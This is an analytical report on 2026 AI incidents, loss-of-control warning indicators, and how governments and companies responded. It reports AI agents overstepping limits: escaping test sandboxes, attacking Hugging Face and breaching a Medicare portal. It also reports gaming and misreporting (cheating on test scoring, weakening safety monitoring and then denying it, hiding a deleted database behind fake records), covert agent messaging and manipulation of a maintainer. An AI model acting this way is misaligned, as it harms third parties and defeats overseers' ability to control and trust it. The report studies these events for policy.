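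Epoch's estimate also gives a rough check on Anthropic's vaguest claim, that it would "not be long" before others had such models. If the trend had continued, leading models would have reached the same level around November 2026, seven months after April, with a confidence interval from July 2026 to May 2027. So defenders had between about three months and a year of lead time, and probably longer before criminals could run such a model without safeguards. By 2 June, Anthropic's partners had used its model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The flaws still had to be repaired, but finding them was a good use of a warning that gave no date.

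The June warning holds up less well. Amazon did find a gap in the safeguards, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. But when Anthropic tested eight other models, including much weaker ones, all eight could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, though Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Commerce Department researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extremely strong.

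### Was fast action good action?

Acting quickly worked well in April because the response was modest. If Mythos had turned out to be hype, the bank chiefs would have spent an afternoon on it and gained some stronger defences. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution that requires so little is worth taking even if the danger is very unlikely.

The directive of 12 June is hard to justify under the same rule. If other public models could do what Fable did in Amazon's report, then taking Fable offline prevented almost none of the possible loss and was not justified, however likely an attack was. Officials may have feared that the technique would unlock much more than Amazon had shown. That would have been a reason to test the technique, and the Commerce Department had a centre for such tests, but the deadline left no time to use it.

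The shutdown also harmed security, because companies and allied governments had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems and lost it without notice. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a presidential memorandum a week earlier had insisted that no company should be able to cut off an AI system on which the US military depends. The government had now made a company cut off US allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

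The standoff produced a better filter and firmer promises of early testing. But officials could probably have got the filter by asking for it and waiting a few days, and Anthropic says it had already been working with the government on such testing for nearly two years. A defender of the directive could argue that it was reversible, and that officials who did not understand the danger were right to stop the model before investigating.

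Developers may also become more reluctant to warn. Several critics thought that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. In an early reaction, the security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A rival could reasonably respond by publishing less about what its own models can do, which would leave officials less informed because they depend on developers for much of what they know.

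Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale for rating safeguard failures, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Each failure would be scored on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion. If the scale had existed on 11 June, Bessent could have asked Jassy how serious the problem was, and both would have understood the answer in the same way.

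## Have AI incidents and warning indicators led to action?

Amazon's June 2026 finding concerned what a person might get Fable 5 to do. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into another company's systems although nobody had told them to. Five months earlier, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had published a list of signs that people might be losing control of AI. Officials could therefore compare events with a list written in advance, which nobody could do with flight training in 2001.

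### Indicators and indications

After choosing indicators, analysts assign people to look for them and record what is normal, so that a change stands out. Evidence that an indicator has appeared is called an indication. If the indicator is "fuel trucks move to the border", a satellite photograph of 200 fuel trucks there is an indication.

A warning sign is useful only if it is rare when there is no danger. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 5 percent, and fuel trucks appear before 90 percent of attacks. If the trucks appear only 10 percent of the time when no attack is coming, seeing them raises the chance of an attack to about 32 percent. If yearly exercises bring them to the border 80 percent of the time when no attack is coming, as Egypt's did before 1973, seeing them raises the chance to only about 5.6 percent.

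The method is harder to apply to AI because nobody has seen a large-scale loss of control. Military analysts know that an army needs fuel to attack, but nobody knows which signs must come before an AI catastrophe, or how often those signs would appear without one.

### Seven indicators and six levels

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, set out the Institute's framework. They drew its seven indicators from research, incidents and meetings with AI companies and other experts:

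- **Scheming:** pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting people or other AI systems to get around controls.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs through false statements or omissions.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, tools or data beyond what is allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that differs from the intended one.
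- **Drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour over repeated updates and use.

Researchers found that all seven warning indicators had already appeared somewhere. In a 2025 case, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against instructions, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the loss.

Some of the indicators are very broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code written by AI as goal misgeneralisation, and cite a study that found security flaws in about 12 percent of AI-generated code. Human programmers write insecure code too, so this indicator would be common whether or not anyone was losing control of AI.

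The framework then grades the overall danger from 0 to 5. "Production" means live systems in real use.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs anywhere |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators together |
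| 4 | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is large |

The Institute did not attach a response to any level, though it wanted companies and officials to agree on responses before the danger grew and cited Britain's terrorism threat levels as a model. Security staff adjust their precautions when Britain raises its terrorism level, but no one would have to do anything if the Institute raised its AI level from 2 to 3, so the Institute's levels are not thresholds.

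### The incidents of 2026

The break-in began during tests of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. The models had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, and many agents were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out of their isolated test computers, exchanged messages without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they reached 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

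OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

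The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI limited their investigation to 7 to 13 July. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why it did not stop them sooner.

Other cases soon emerged. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes how Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions during its own tests. In the most serious, an agent invented identities to press an open-source project's maintainer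 to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI also described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied having done so.

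On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The model had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one of the company's smaller models had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose website marked it as spam.

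### Which level had AI reached?

On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology rated the incidents known by then at Level 2, though its criteria could support any rating from 1 to 4.

The lowest rating depends on the word "production". The Institute reasoned that the models had affected live systems, which seems right, since Hugging Face's users had not agreed to take part in a test. But because the models were under test, someone could argue that the signs had appeared only in controlled tests, which is Level 1.

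The higher ratings depend on how many criteria an incident must meet. The Institute found two indicators in the Hugging Face case, which meets one criterion for Level 3. It found three in the British case (deception, manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition), which meets one criterion for Level 4. But the British case caused no known harm, and such incidents were not yet widespread, so it falls well short if an incident must meet every Level 4 criterion.

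If meeting one criterion is enough, AI had reached Level 4 before the framework came out. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues assigned three indicators to the database deletion, which also involved concealment and harm. They took no position on what level AI had reached at the time.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) gives a simpler test: the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Hugging Face contained the break-in and the maintainer rejected the code, so both incidents fall below Level 4 on this test. By October, though, a Level 2 rating was hard to defend, because two companies had reported many cases in which models got around restrictions to finish a task, some of them outside formal tests. This is the consistent pattern that Level 3 describes.

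Other researchers grade an event by its consequences. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) rate how severe it is and how hard it is to stop. Their lowest category, "deviation", covers limited harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be stopped, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The Hugging Face break-in was a deviation. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions encourage false alarms over minor events. Their categories avoid that, but an event's rating rises only after it has done damage, so the ratings give less lead time than a list of early signs.

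### The signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the July attack. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the same kind of activity, but the staff on call let the test continue. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the affected system, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

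This resembles the CIA's failure to tell the FBI about two of the future hijackers, except that everyone here worked for one company. OpenAI had the evidence, but nobody had agreed in advance that unauthorised messages between agents were a reason to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was unaware of the attack while it was happening. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

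Hindsight makes those signals look clearer than they were. A large company's monitoring tools raise many alerts, and most lead to nothing. But the test was supposed to have no internet access, so any access clearly broke a rule. Staff did not need to foresee the attack on Hugging Face to pause the test and find out how the access was possible.

### How long disclosure and action took

| Event | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Response |
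|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents | From 12 May | An OpenAI team, late May; the public, 5 August | Security incident opened on 5 July, after the outage |
| Hugging Face break-in | From 10 July | The public, 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July | Bill in Congress on 23 July; California lawsuit on 16 November |
| Medicare portal breach | June | The Australian government, September | Plans for a crackdown on AI, reported in November |
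| False tip to police | July | Anthropic and the police, about two months later | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |

The public heard about the Hugging Face break-in quickly because the victim detected it. Hugging Face defends itself partly with AI, and a less prepared organisation might not have noticed the break-in. Discovery took months when it depended on the developer. Agents can move much faster. At Hugging Face, they went from finding passwords to controlling large parts of its systems in about two days.

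Developers made the quickest changes. OpenAI locked away the research model that had led the attack, delayed some training and put more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning. It also postponed its next model, Astra, which it has since released. OpenAI adopted these limits voluntarily, and Anthropic also chose to cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models if the secretary of homeland security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, before the break-in was public, so the incident gave the sponsors an example but did not inspire the bill. Companies would also have to report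 some incidents, such as those that cause ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but only if they happen outside structured testing. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, but the federal government imposed no binding limit in response. In June, the government had ordered two Anthropic models offline within a day of hearing about a gap in their safeguards, though the gap had led to no known attack. The OpenAI event was more serious but drew a weaker federal response, perhaps because the danger came from a model that was not on sale and officials were on better terms with OpenAI than with Anthropic.

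States went further. Several attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August. In November California sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The signs from May and June could help the state's case. OpenAI can answer that those signs are easier to interpret now than they were then, and the court will have to avoid hindsight bias. If California wins, the suit could produce the first binding limit to come directly from one of these incidents.

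Australia's prime minister said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor but called it "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) links the government's plans to the breach, which is believable because the government was itself the victim. These plans count only as attention, the lowest level of action.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This counts as preparation. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for a similar purpose in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, because a misunderstood event could cause a war. AI agents that break into foreign computers could easily be mistaken for a state's hackers. The channel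 will help only if each government hears about incidents from its own companies in time. Australia waited about three months to hear about the Medicare incident.

### What a warning shot needs

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", a harmful event short of catastrophe that shows people a larger danger. Researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development have listed eight conditions for such an event to lead to effective action. The table applies these conditions to the Hugging Face incident.

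| Condition | Did the Hugging Face break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| It actually happens | Yes |
| It comes early enough for a response to work | Probably, though laws and treaties can take years |
| It makes a strong impression | Weakly; it injured no one and interrupted no essential service |
| It happens suddenly | Partly; the attack took days, but related disclosures lasted months |
| It surprises people | Partly; specialists had predicted such behaviour |
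| People attribute it to AI | Yes; OpenAI confirmed it |
| It turns people against further AI development | Partly; it led to a lawsuit but also strengthened the case for AI-based defences |
| A suitable response is ready | Partly; bills existed, but legislators disagreed about them |

The Hugging Face incident made little impression outside the industry, where few people use the site and stolen passwords are hard to picture. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), the head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025 writes that such incidents are easy to dismiss because they did no serious harm, and compares ignoring them to the "failure of imagination" before 9/11.

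A more shocking event would not necessarily work better. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic killed millions, and scientists still debate whether it began with a laboratory leak, yet governments did little to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous. A shock can also produce the wrong response. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, companies might say they need to build more powerful AI faster to defend against the next one.

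The eight conditions are a reasonable checklist, but nobody has tested them against a large set of past disasters. They also set a high standard by defining success as restraint strong enough to prevent human extinction. By that standard, a law requiring every incident to be reported within a day would count as a failure, even though it would give governments much better warning.

### Would competitors slow down?

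Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a warning shot alone will not slow a race to build AGI. The model has two competitors. The first to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the winner takes the whole prize, V. Otherwise both sides suffer a loss of D. The average results are:

- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

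The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when the second is subtracted from the first. That leaves πV − I, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. Suppose π is 80 percent, V is 3 and I is 1, and a warning shot convinces both sides that D is 20 instead of 10. The difference between the two lines is 1.4 before and after the warning shot, so the choice stays the same.

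| | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −2 | −4 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Both sides would be better off if neither deployed, because each would then get zero. But each expects the other to deploy, so each prefers to be first. Distrust makes this worse, because if each side thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, a larger D gives it more reason to hurry.

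The result depends on the assumption that a competitor who waits faces the same catastrophe anyway, because its rival will deploy. Tan contrasts this with a RAND model in which competitors can still choose whether to race, and both may hold back if the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeds the benefit of being first. Which model fits better depends on whether the United States and China, or the leading companies, could verify that their rivals had stopped.

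Tan also assumes that a warning shot changes beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be. The Hugging Face break-in provided little evidence about that and more about how reliably developers can control their models, which is closer to π. If the break-in convinced both sides that π was 30 percent instead of 80, the advantage of deploying first would fall from 1.4 to −0.1, and each would rather wait. So even in this model, an incident can slow a race if it lowers competitors' confidence in their own safety work.

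Tan thinks a warning shot can work if it leads governments to change the rewards, for instance by sharing the prize or by making whoever deploys unsafe AI pay. In the example, charging only the first mover a penalty of 10 after a failure would turn the advantage of 1.4 into a disadvantage of 0.6. California's lawsuit is a small step toward such a penalty. But Tan wants companies to put up the money before they deploy, because no court would be left to collect it after an extinction.

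OpenAI's delays after July are some evidence that companies can slow down even while they compete. They are weak evidence against the model, because it concerns a final decision with everything at stake, and a delay of a few weeks rarely decides who wins.

### Do repeated incidents add up or wear off?

Some people expect incidents to build support for policy gradually, without any single shock. Aviation became safe in roughly this way. American investigators examine every airliner crash, and rules and designs improve as a result. A single event can also lead to the passage of a long-debated proposal. Congress had debated a comprehensive oil spill liability law for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed one the following year.

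Investigators can learn from a crash because they can usually find out what failed. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI companies cannot do this and instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, which was truer in 2025 than it is now. OpenAI's review found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and that its models had never solved 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Neither finding fully explains the agents' behaviour, but both suggest changes that engineers can make. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

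The opposite view is that people get used to small incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares predict in their supplement that when AI models "try a little harder to escape tomorrow, it won't be news". Unlike in the cry-wolf effect, the events are real, and people relax because they keep ending well. This happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but managers came to treat the damage as acceptable because those shuttles had come home safely. The OpenAI staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have made a similar mistake, although there is no direct evidence of their reasons.

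Australia's prime minister and the Philadelphia police reacted angrily to incidents in the autumn of 2026, after months of similar news, and California sued after that. The record so far therefore does not show people simply losing interest. The strongest reactions came from governments and agencies that the incidents had affected or that had a legal duty to act. The nineteenth case on a company's list, however, will probably attract less news coverage than the first.

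A count of incidents can mislead whether it rises or falls. Anthropic found its six test runs, about one in 23,500, only because it searched for them after the Hugging Face break-in, so a rising count may reflect better searching. A falling count could mean that models had become safer or better at avoiding detection. To distinguish these explanations, companies would have to report how many runs they checked, how they checked them and what they found.

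The former CISA head proposes a council of government officials and AI companies that would meet every week to examine incidents and near misses. A senior White House official would then have to decide what to do about them. The council could notice a trend that no longer made news. Unlike the Institute's levels, the proposal would also make a particular person responsible for the decision.
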